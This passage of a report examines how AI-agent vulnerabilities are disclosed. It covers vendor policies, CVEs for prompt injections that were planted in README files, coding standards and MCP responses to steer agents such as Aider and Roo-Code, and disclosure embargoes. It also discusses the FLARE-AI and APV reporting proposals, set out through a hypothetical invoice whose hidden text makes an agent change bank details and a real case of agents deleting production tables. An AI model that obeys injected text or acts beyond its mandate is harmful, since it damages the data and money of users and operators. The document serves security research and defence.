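| Subject of the report | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

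Piao and colleagues report a 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection. That figure is correct for the policies that mention prompt injection, but at most 14 do. About 95% of the vendors had not stated a position.

Policies were most welcoming when they described a flaw by its result, such as access to another customer's data, rather than by the technique. A researcher who used prompt injection to read someone else's files may therefore do better to report the file access as the flaw and explain that the injection made it possible.

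Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws in general. Eight wanted a demonstrable effect on security, seven regarded the results as expected model behaviour, five said the flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaws. Researchers can answer some of these objections with a better demonstration, but they can do little about "expected behaviour", because a more reliable attack only confirms that the model behaves that way.

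A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. The largest group in the study, 115 vendors, had reporting channels but had not addressed AI flaws in their policies. One of them, Cursor, had still patched a flaw that let prompt injection run code through its agent. Only seven vendors with a reporting channel refused all reports of AI flaws.

Vendors that encourage reports do not always publish advisories either. Anthropic and Google are among the nine vendors that the researchers found most actively invite AI reports, but both paid Guan without publishing an advisory about the attack.

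The team compared the policies with 320 incidents in a public database and with papers from four security conferences to see whether the policies had kept up. The policies lagged most clearly on model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of model extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

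The delay for prompt injection was shorter, and the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers credit the software company Asana with a policy on prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, but they give the month as March in one place and June in another, so the date may be unreliable. A broader and more reliable comparison shows that 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the research papers. Most vendors therefore addressed AI flaws in writing only after researchers and the press had been discussing them for some time.

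They may have accepted such reports earlier under their general rules, as Cursor did. The figures also stop in August 2025, before most of the disputes over agent tools. LangChain alone has rewritten its rules several times since then. Gartner's lists favour commercial products, so the sample poorly represents open-source projects run by a few volunteers.

### CVE IDs for text in a README

A flaw can receive a CVE ID despite a vendor's refusal or silence. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a program that audits agents. The program maps the routes through an agent's code from outside input to dangerous operations, uses a language model to write a test for each route, and runs the tests. The researchers ran it on five popular open-source agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code). In about three hours and twenty minutes in total, it found 44 flaws, which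 security experts then reviewed by hand. Twelve of the flaws have CVE IDs.

In six of the twelve, the attacker supplied only text that the agent would read while working. In one of these, CVE-2026-10176, a coding standard (a file of rules for writing a project's code) led Aider to produce unsafe database queries. The table lists the other five.

| CVE ID | Agent | Where the text was | Maintainers' reported response |
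|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-10175 | Aider | README file | None |
| CVE-2026-19060 | MetaGPT | Coding standard | None |
| CVE-2026-81833 | Roo-Code | Comments in code | Project no longer supported |
| CVE-2026-81834 | Roo-Code | Hidden comments in a README file | Project no longer supported |
| CVE-2026-81835 | Roo-Code | Response from an MCP server | Project no longer supported |

Guan's attack also used only text, and none of the three vendors assigned an ID. The results differed more because of who decided whether to assign one than because of the attacks.

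The full record for the Aider flaw, published by GCVE (2026), lists VulDB as the CNA that assigned the ID. VulDB is a vulnerability database that takes submissions from its users. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19058* (2026) lists VulDB as the assigner of another MetaGPT ID from the same study. The remaining records in the table have nearly the same wording, so VulDB probably assigned those IDs too. The Aider record credits a VulDB user whose username matches the email address of Tao Chen, a lead author of the AgentLens study. The researchers could therefore obtain an ID without persuading Aider's maintainers that the tool had a vulnerability.

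There is no sign that the maintainers either accept or dispute these IDs. According to the record, Aider's maintainers had not answered an issue report about the flaw. MetaGPT's developers "did not respond in any way", according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19060* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Roo-Code's developers replied that the flaws affect "a project we no longer support" and that they don't encourage anyone to use it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81834* (2026). They gave the same answer about an ordinary path traversal flaw in the agent, so their reply doesn't show what they think about prompt injection.

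Aider's maintainers may also have had little chance to respond in private. The CVE record links to a public GitHub issue and labels it as containing an exploit. VulDB created its entry on 30 May, and the CVE record appeared the next day. According to the record, the project learned of the problem "early", but the record does not give a date.

Some of the records would be hard for a maintainer to use. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026) gives the affected file in Roo-Code as "malicious_mcp_server.py", which is evidently the attacker's server from the demonstration and not part of the product. The record for MetaGPT's coding-standard flaw places it in an "unknown function" and covers versions up to 0.8.2, but Lv and colleagues tested source code labelled 1.0.0. A scanner that relied on this record could therefore miss the version they attacked.

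The Aider record lists one affected version and no fix. GitLab's database of package advisories still includes the flaw, as *CVE-2026-10175* (2026), so a scanner that uses the database can warn Aider's users but can't point them to a safe version.

VulDB rated the attack on Aider as requiring no user action, although someone has to run Aider on a repository that contains the hostile README. Some vendors in *Takedown* rejected reports because the attacks required the same kind of user action. Both positions are hard to defend under CVSS. The rating should record that a user takes part, but this should not disqualify the flaw.

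Whether these IDs are justified depends on the case. In Aider, one model plans a change and passes the plan to a second model that edits the code. The researchers found that Aider turns off a protective step during this handover. The maintainers could restore that step, so the record does describe a fixable flaw in the framework.

MetaGPT's coding standard is a weaker case. The agent wrote unsafe database queries because a file of coding rules required them, and the agent is meant to follow that file. Anyone who can edit a project's coding standard can already influence its code, including code written by people. The maintainers could warn users about coding standards from strangers, but it is hard to say what a fixed version would do differently.

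Another of Aider's IDs, CVE-2026-10177, shows how much the decision to call something a flaw depends on who is judging. Aider can fetch web pages, and it did not check whether an address belonged to an internal service. Unit 42 did not count a similar gap in CrewAI's web reader as a flaw in the framework. Aider even asks the user to confirm before it fetches a page, though it does not warn that the address is internal.

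The IDs are also distributed unevenly among the five agents. Of the flaws the researchers confirmed, 12 of the 24 in Aider, MetaGPT and Roo-Code have public IDs, but none of the 20 in Goose and Cline do. The researchers are withholding details of undisclosed flaws, so the maintainers of Goose and Cline may be working on fixes. If so, the public records appeared first for the projects where nobody seemed to be preparing a fix. Users of those projects had little to gain from delayed disclosure, but they also had no fix to install. For another Roo-Code flaw from the study, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81836* (2026), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, advises replacing or isolating the agent.

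### Who is missing from the response rates

The email study is good evidence that many agent developers do not acknowledge a serious report before the researchers publish, since 45 of the 67 in the study had not. It doesn't establish a response rate for agent projects in general, because its team, like the other two, didn't choose agents at random.

Wu and colleagues discarded 41 of their 104 candidate applications and checked that the rest had a public presence and a history of releases. This makes the test of the software more realistic, but it probably raises the response rate, since developers who have abandoned a project are less likely to answer. Lv and colleagues chose agents with more than 24,000 stars on GitHub. Some popular projects, such as Roo-Code and MetaGPT, did not answer, but less popular ones may well answer even less often.

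The number of projects recorded as silent also depends on how long researchers wait for a reply. Cline took 63 days to acknowledge Mindgard's report and Langflow took 66 days to acknowledge OX's, so a team that stopped counting after 60 days would have recorded both as silent. The email study does not give the dates of its reports and replies.

The researchers also reported essentially the same attack to all 67 vendors, so the 33% measures only their response to one contested kind of finding. Vendors might have answered more often if the reports had described an ordinary coding mistake. The 470 OpenClaw advisories cover many kinds of flaw, but only under one project's rules.

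The most serious gap is the lack of data on rejected reports. To calculate how often vendors accept reports, a reader needs to know how many they accepted, rejected, marked as duplicates and left unanswered. Lee and colleagues omit the rejected reports. Lv and colleagues give outcomes only for the flaws with public IDs. Wu and colleagues describe all their remaining reports as under review or being fixed, but do not explain how they know this about vendors that had not acknowledged the risk. Some of those vendors may not have read the report, while others may have read it and decided that prompt injection was not their problem.

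Researchers could publish these outcomes without naming a product. A list giving the date of each report, the date of any reply and the vendor's decision would not help an attacker find an unpatched agent.

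## Embargoes, slow updates and the EU reporting duty

Maintainers who accept a report have to decide how long to keep it secret. An embargo protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime and users install the fix afterwards. AI agents now help attackers find the same flaw more easily, and people using such agents send maintainers far more reports than before. Since September 2026, EU law has also required many companies to tell the authorities within 24 hours about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

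### What an embargo is for

An embargo gives maintainers time to release a fix before attackers have a working way to exploit the flaw. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) describes an exchange in which the researcher reports the flaw and keeps it confidential, and the maintainers respond quickly, investigate and credit the researcher.

Project Zero's limit is 90 days. The OCaml security team, which handles reports about the OCaml programming language, usually uses the same period. The CERT Coordination Center's limit is 45 days.

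Long embargoes still happen. Researchers at Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in the programming language PHP that could let an outsider run code on websites built with WordPress or Drupal. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, Wiz reported its findings on 24 August, PHP's team acknowledged them four weeks later, on 21 September, and patched releases came out on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Anyone with similar models could have found the same flaw during that time.

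### Ten minutes after a public fix

Open-source maintainers often develop fixes in public so that more people can review them. Developing a security fix this way can alert attackers to the vulnerability before users can install a patched release.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, published a fix this way in August. The flaw was in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, and could let a stranger read files outside the folder a server shares. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the report to 11 August and the public fix to 14 August. A release containing the fix followed about a week later.

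*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that within about ten minutes of the fix becoming public, Madhavapeddy's web server was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack. To test how much an attacker would need to know, Madhavapeddy had also asked an AI agent, before studying the patch, to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. The agent needed less than a minute to write an exploit that worked on a local server.

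Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes no longer buy much time, because an agent needs only a rough direction to search in, which a question on a mailing list or an odd code change could provide. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the proposed remedy as faster patching and release. Madhavapeddy acknowledges that this is hard for small projects. Google can send updates straight to Chrome users, but OCaml's maintainers don't control the machines that run their software. They also need time to check that a fix doesn't break anything.

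Some fixes stay unreleased much longer because of an oversight. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses research into flaws that maintainers have fixed on a project's main branch but not in a released version. Bressers says such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

The requests Madhavapeddy cites as evidence could be a coincidence. They arrived at a single server, automated scanners routinely try this kind of path on public websites, and there is no count of similar requests before the fix. The test with DeepSeek is more convincing, though Madhavapeddy already knew which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for.

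Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The descriptions helped the agent greatly, so keeping them secret worked well against that model. However, the experiment is about two years old, and newer models find many flaws without a description.

Madhavapeddy also writes that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, which means that attackers often began before a patch existed. That is a good reason to write patches faster, but those attackers could not have learned of the flaw from the patch.

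Two cases involving AI and data tools are more direct evidence. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, an open-source Python notebook, nine hours after the advisory came out, although nobody had published a demonstration. For CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in the agent-building tool Langflow, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

### Why secrecy still has some value

The cohttp case is better evidence against publishing a fix before its release than against embargoes. The fix became public about a week before users could install it, which effectively ended the secrecy. If the maintainers had prepared the fix in a private fork and published it together with the release, no one watching the repository would have had a head start.

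The maintainers of HTTP.jl, a web library for the Julia language, did something close to this. *Security PSA* announces 16 advisories together with version 2.4.0, which fixes all the flaws they describe. Anthropic had found the flaws with a version of Claude Mythos and disclosed them privately to Julia's security team.

Users still have to update quickly after such a release, and Schneier (2026) argues that they now have to patch "immediately" because AI systems are good at working out an exploit from a patch. This makes it more important to have the release ready before anyone publishes the details.

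Valsorda, a former head of the Go programming language's security team, thinks confidentiality matters much less than it used to because attackers can ask their own models to find flaws. But Valsorda also expects attackers to struggle, as maintainers do, to tell which of a model's many findings are real. If so, a leaked report still helps attackers by showing them which finding to pursue.

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues on behalf of the software company Red Hat that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, despite AI's speed. Embargoes can also favour some users over others. Saini's *AI Openness* describes companies that privately collect flaws found by AI and give the fixes to paying subscribers or approved members before the public, which leaves everyone else exposed for longer, often without knowing it.

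The evidence supports ending embargoes as soon as a tested release is ready, with a limit of 45 or 90 days for slow projects. This works for defects in framework code. If the problem is a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, no release will end the embargo, and waiting only delays the advice to restrict what the agent can do.

### What AI-written reports did to curl

Faster fixes require maintainers with time to write them. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer program and library curl, has published unusually detailed figures on how AI-written reports use up that time.

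In 2025 the main problem was worthless reports. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions to curl were AI "slop" and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. According to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, other projects also closed their bounty programmes or banned AI-written reports.

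The reports then improved, but their number kept rising.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One day in May 2026 | 18 | Not stated |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not stated |
| One batch in November 2026 | 45 | 11% |

The spring figures are from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). According to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026, the 18 reports were as many as curl used to receive in two months. The October rate is from Stenberg's email of 24 October 2026. By then, worthless reports had practically disappeared, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent.

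Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the November batch, which came from a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. The service listed 45 vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was therefore right that something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, but it greatly overstated how many were security problems. (curl had also recently raised its own threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which lowers the 11%.)

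Other projects, such as the file-copying tool rclone, have the same problem. Rclone's maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he estimates that about 75% of them contained something worth examining. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign a CVE ID to an rclone advisory and now takes three to four weeks, so he has to publish fixed versions before their IDs exist.

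curl's maintainers tried a complete break first. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, even though curl is a CNA and the CVE rules can require a response within 72 hours. Nobody needed to assign an emergency ID during the month, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). At the start of August, Stenberg did not yet know whether the pause had helped attackers.

The curl project then gave up embargoes for most flaws. Until October, only the reporter and curl's security team could see a report under investigation (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Since 26 October, researchers have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues, and only reports of more serious flaws stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. He admits that attackers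 will get slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but sees no way to avoid this. Refusing minor reports altogether would not work, because someone else in the CVE Program could assign the CVE IDs on appeal.

This is a reasonable compromise for curl, since over 90% of its reports in recent years were below high severity. It would be riskier for an agent framework, where the severity of a flaw depends heavily on how each user has deployed the agent. OpenClaw's acceptance gate instead reduces the work by requiring more evidence from each reporter.

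### Flowise had a fix for seven months

Users who don't update can remain exposed even when an embargo works as intended. GCVE's *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025) reproduces an advisory published on 15 September 2025 for Flowise, the open-source agent-building tool whose command filter OX later bypassed. This earlier flaw was in a component that connects Flowise to MCP servers. The component ran the connection settings a user entered as JavaScript, without any security check.

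NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) shows that GitHub submitted the CVE record on 22 September and that Flowise 3.0.6 contains the fix. The severity score is 10, the maximum. According to the Flowise advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, an attacker needs only an access token. The attack does not require prompt injection.

The first known exploitation came the following April. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck announced in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*, that the company's monitoring network had detected the activity early that morning. An article reposted on longform.social gives the date as 6 April 2026, 203 days after the advisory. VulnCheck may have missed earlier attacks.

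Condon also reported 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise instances on the public internet. Their operators all needed to read the advisory, or update for some other reason, to get the fix. The count includes instances that already had the fix, so it doesn't show how many were vulnerable. All the activity VulnCheck had seen came from a single IP address.

Some users may never have received an alert, because Dependabot would not necessarily warn someone who had simply installed Flowise on a server. Automatic updates would reach more of these people, but they could also install a malicious release. When Cline's publishing credentials were exposed, Khan advised Cline users to turn automatic updates off.

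Software distributors can also delay fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) dates the CVE record for the cohttp flaw to 29 August. Debian is a major Linux distribution, and its tracking page, *CVE-2026-82481*, lists every version of cohttp it packages as vulnerable. Someone who installs cohttp through Debian cannot get the fix that way until Debian packages it.

### The EU's 24-hour deadline

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, entered into force in December 2024. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from the Irish cybersecurity authority, confirms that the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. The full technical requirements take effect in December 2027.

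Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
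| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month |

A company that sells a coding agent in the EU must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, and a full notification within 72 hours, whether or not it has a fix. The duty doesn't apply to a flaw that a researcher has reported but nobody has exploited, so ordinary embargoes can continue.

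The law has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support a project without selling it. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), they must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. TechTarget says the duty starts on 11 September for both stewards and manufacturers, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page refers to manufacturers "and, once applicable, open-source software stewards", which suggests that the stewards' duty had not yet begun. ENISA is the better source because it runs the platform. A volunteer who maintains an agent framework in their spare time is probably neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

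Under Commission guidance from July, a manufacturer must keep reporting after it ends support, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, an article by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The answer Roo-Code's developers gave researchers would therefore not excuse a manufacturer. The deadline depends on when the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, and a customer's complaint or a news story can be enough to make it aware. A company that ignores messages, as Cline did for 39 days, could have trouble showing when it first knew.

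It is less clear whether prompt injection counts as an actively exploited vulnerability, which TechTarget describes as a security flaw that attackers have used in the real world. An attack that got past an approval check would fit that description. If text on a web page caused an agent to send out a private file using tools it was allowed to use, the manufacturer could argue that the product had no flaw, as vendors have done in response to researchers' reports.

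The duty to report severe incidents may cover more of these cases. TechTarget's description of such incidents includes events that compromise sensitive data or run malicious code in a product, so the duty depends on the result of an attack, not on whether the manufacturer accepts that there was a vulnerability. Theft of private files through prompt injection could qualify, but ENISA also requires an effect on the product's security, and a manufacturer might dispute that there was one.

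The manufacturer would also have to learn of the theft. When an agent sends a file through a permitted tool, the record can look like ordinary use, and the 24 hours don't begin until someone recognises it as an attack.

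## Two proposals for recording agent flaws

The EU's reporting duties apply once attackers have exploited a vulnerability or a severe incident has occurred, and a CVE ID requires a weakness in a product. A company's agent may be able to do serious damage with tools it has permission to use, yet the company may have nothing to report under either system. In 2026 two groups proposed records that could cover such cases. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a form for reporting any flaw in an AI system to several organisations at once. An agentic posture vulnerability, or APV, is an entry a company makes in its own records when its agents have too much power or too few checks.

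Neither kind of record requires an affected version or a fix. They differ mainly in who gets to read them.

### A form for any flaw

The idea behind FLARE-AI goes back to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from the Stanford University AI research centre CRFM and its partners. The paper proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standard reports on to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues instead use software to pass on reports and let the reporter choose who receives them.

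They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This resembles the second part of the CVE definition but extends beyond security. Biased answers and successful prompt injections both count as flaws, so the reporter doesn't have to prove that either is a vulnerability.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear.

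Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. A full report can have up to 30 fields, and several of the optional ones suit prompt injection. A reporter can include steps to reproduce the attack, a session identifier so that the developer can find the logs, and statistics on how often the attack works. With those statistics, a maintainer whose first attempt fails would know how many more to make.

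Structured fields don't guarantee accurate answers. In the researchers' sample report, someone has recovered part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the company's public interface. The description names only two models, ada and babbage, but the affected-system field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo. A developer who relied on that field could start by investigating the wrong model.

### From one report to several recipients

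FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the system and the flaw in the report. These recipients can include AI developers, incident databases and security agencies. Reporters can change the selection, or download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

If several products share a flaw, the CERT Coordination Center is probably the most useful place to report it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the center's platform for handling vulnerability reports. Staff there review each report and, if they think it warrants action, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign CVE IDs and publish vulnerability notes. A FLARE-AI report can lead to a CVE record, but the two have different purposes.

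| | FLARE-AI report | CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any flaw or incident in an AI system | A vulnerability in a product |
| Who decides that it qualifies | The reporter | A CNA |
| Who can read it | Recipients the reporter chooses | Anyone |
| Main use | Helping recipients investigate | Helping users find affected software |

In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that compiles users' reports of service outages. The comparison could mislead users, because FLARE-AI has no public list of reports where they could look up a product.

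The routing was also far from complete when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the system as a demo on 1 July. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is thin. Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers, 14 academics and four people at bodies that coordinate vulnerability reports. Security researchers in the group used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Their comments led to improvements such as an "unknown" option for reporters who can't identify the model. Longpre and colleagues do not say how many people took part in these sessions, how many finished a report or how long it took. They leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and triage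 speed to future research.

The 32 organisations include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but no small open-source agent project such as OpenClaw or Cline. The researchers acknowledge that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations with the resources to build them into their systems. A volunteer maintainer would probably receive a FLARE-AI report as an ordinary email.

### A record for the company that runs the agent

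Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) propose the APV in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper published in August. All three work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for AI coding agents and could benefit if companies adopted the APV.

By "posture" they mean the lasting combination of an agent's settings, tools, credentials and network access. The same posture can lead to a deleted table in one session and a leaked password in the next, so a rule that detects one of these actions will miss the other. They therefore want companies to track the posture that makes both possible. It qualifies as an APV if it meets four conditions:

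- The combination of access and controls lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to a kind of task that the company has approved or routinely expects.
- The agent can cause a consequential effect.
- That effect exceeds the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence for the company to govern the agent's power.

The mandate is what someone has authorised the agent to do. The company works it out from the user's instructions, tickets, policies and approved exceptions. An agent is not authorised to delete data just because it has a tool that can. If the evidence leaves it unclear whether an action was authorised, a person has to review it.

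The last two conditions exclude incomplete logging on a harmless agent. Whether a check was "required" is still a matter of judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that the line between an APV and an ordinary missing control is not always clear.

### Two deleted tables

Their example is an anonymised case from a real team. Three developers had turned off the approval prompts on their coding agents because they interrupted their work. Their machines held credentials for live production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary ones that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild. A later review found that the deletions were authorised and that no production data had been lost.

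By this description, no product was defective. The agents ran without approval because the developers had chosen that setting, and the databases carried out valid commands from an authorized account. No supplier could fix the problem by releasing a new version. The CVE rules on well-documented changes to defaults would also weigh against assigning an ID.

Salomon and colleagues contrast this with CVE-2025-55284, in which Claude Code's default list of permitted commands was too broad and allowed unauthorised file reads. Anthropic was able to fix that list in version 1.0.4.

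The team's posture still meets all four conditions. The settings and credentials remained in place after each session, debugging is routine work, the agents could delete production tables, and no independent check ran before a deletion. The minimum record has eight fields, which the researchers fill in roughly as follows.

| Field | Content for this case |
|---|---|
| Identity and class | Development agents can alter or delete production tables without a separate check |
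| Exposure window and scope | Three agent configurations, from when someone first verified both conditions until either changed |
| Mandate basis | Authorised debugging, and whether anyone explicitly asked for changes to production tables |
| Effective authority and gap | Inherited credentials allow deletion, and no check distinguishes a temporary table from a critical one |
| Evidence | Agent settings, session and database logs, the later review and the two deletions |
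| Owner and disposition | Named owners, who fix the problem or accept the risk until a review date |
| Remediation | Read-only access by default, temporary extra access, and separate authorisation before changes to production tables |
| Closure evidence | A new test of every affected configuration, with its scope and date |

To close the record after a fix, the company would have to test all three configurations and confirm that an agent can no longer change production tables without separate authorisation. A month without deletions would not be enough. A new alert for the deletion command would not be enough either, since an agent could damage the data in other ways. Cline would have caught its mistake with the npm token by testing this way.

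A company can also close a record by formally accepting the risk, even though its agents can still delete the tables. The researchers sensibly require a named owner and a review date in that case, but a label such as "accepted" would be clearer than "closed".

The case explains the idea well but gives little evidence of how much companies need it. The underlying records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account, and the researchers state that it does not measure how common such exposures are. They suggest testing whether APV records lead to more verified fixes and shorter exposure than the usual handling of individual alerts, but the paper has no results from such a test.

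### One attack under both schemes

Suppose a company uses an open-source agent to process invoices. The agent reads attachments and can edit suppliers' details in the accounting system. Its documentation warns that hostile text in an invoice can manipulate the model, and recommends turning on approval for changes to bank details. The company has not turned it on. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden text, and the agent replaces a supplier's account number with the attacker's. An engineer notices the change before the company makes any payments.

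The agent behaved as documented, so its maintainers would probably not publish an advisory.

With FLARE-AI, the engineer could send one report to the model's developer, the agent's maintainers and the CERT Coordination Center. Any of them could investigate, but other companies with the same settings would learn of the attack only if a recipient contacted them or published something about it. The center's staff would first have to decide whether the case warranted action, and the maintainers could tell them too that the behaviour was documented.

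With an APV record, the company would name someone to restrict changes to bank details, then test that the agent could not change them without approval. The company could have opened the record before the attack, because an APV does not require an incident, but nobody outside the company would hear about it.

| Who might learn of the attack | From a FLARE-AI report | From an APV record |
|---|---|---|
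| The company's security team | Yes, since its engineer files the report | Yes |
| The model's developer | If the engineer selects it and delivery works | No |
| The agent's maintainers | If the engineer selects them and delivery works | No |
| Other companies using the agent | Only if a recipient warns them | No |

The engineer could reasonably use both, since the APV record would get the company's own agent fixed and the FLARE-AI report might lead to a warning for others.

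### More records and no duty to file them

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that schemes like FLARE-AI can face a flood of reports, many of them minor, and need the backing of credible organisations. The risk of a flood is serious, given the harm AI-written reports have already done to curl. A form that sends one report to a dozen recipients could give all of them the same work. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI suggested software that recognises near-duplicates, but Longpre and colleagues do not list this among their main design changes. They respond to the complaint about yet another reporting system by saying that FLARE-AI connects the existing ones and can convert reports into the formats they use.

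Nobody has to file either kind of record. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 18 June 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop a programme for "voluntary reporting" of flaws. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office, describes it as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. A developer that considers prompt injection expected behaviour would have little reason to take part. Avijit Ghosh, who co-led FLARE-AI, and his colleagues are more optimistic, telling Knight that the bill would give developers an incentive to fix their systems.

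Salomon and colleagues also have to explain why companies need APVs when OWASP, a non-profit that lists common security risks, already has a category called Excessive Agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the output go wrong. Its root causes are tools that do too much, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without approval. In OWASP's example, an assistant that only needs to read email can also send it, and a hostile message makes it forward private information. A read-only tool, read-only permission or a rule that the user must press "send" would prevent this.

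The deleted tables fit the category easily, since the agents had broad permissions and no approval step. Salomon and colleagues agree, and say that an APV is not a new kind of risk. They reply that OWASP names the risk, whereas an APV tracks one instance of it in a particular company until someone deals with it. This distinction is fair, and is much like the one between a CWE category and a CVE ID. A company that already tracks unsafe settings could get much the same benefit by adding the mandate and closure fields to its existing tickets.

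OWASP's categories, which FLARE-AI uses to classify flaws, also overlap, so two reporters could easily file the same attack differently. The invoice attack could count as prompt injection or Excessive Agency. It could also count as "agent goal hijack" or "tool misuse and exploitation", two entries in a separate OWASP list for agents that Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has expanded the mappings between its lists, which should help recipients match reports of the same attack.

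In the 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten, Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, and prompt injection stayed first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Incomplete advisories, such as Cline's and those for Semantic Kernel, are probably another reason for the low count. FLARE-AI's optional fields for describing an attacker's methods could improve incident counts if reporters fill them in and recipients publish them.

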